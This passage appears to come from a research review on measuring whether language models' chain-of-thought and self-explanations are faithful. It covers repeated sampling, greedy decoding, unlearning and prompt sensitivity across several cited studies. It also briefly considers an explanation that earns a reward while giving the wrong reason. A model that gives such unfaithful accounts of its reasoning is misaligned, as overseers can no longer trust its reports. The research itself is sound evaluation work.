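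Repeated sampling greatly reduces the problem. With 100 runs, the standard error of that 80 percent is only 4 points. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question and read the answer from the model's probabilities, so their averages do not depend on a single lucky run. *Thought Branches* goes further and treats the distribution of answers as the thing to explain. Doi and colleagues, Cheah and colleagues, and Tapwal and colleagues generated the outputs they tested by always picking the most probable next token. This removes most of the randomness, but it shows only one of the answers users might get.

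Unlearning addresses the objection that a model may answer from memory, because it changes what the model has memorized. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can itself alter the prediction, which is harder to address. Cheah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by generating the explanation in a separate context after the answer.

A more serious difficulty is that models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and neither repeated sampling nor a fixed output removes this problem. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, the word "tutorially" changed a model's answer about giving directions. The word's meaning may have mattered, or any odd word in that position might have had the same effect. If any odd word would have had that effect, an explanation that discusses the word's meaning would earn the reward but give the wrong reason. Inserting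 several unrelated words at the same point would help distinguish the two cases.
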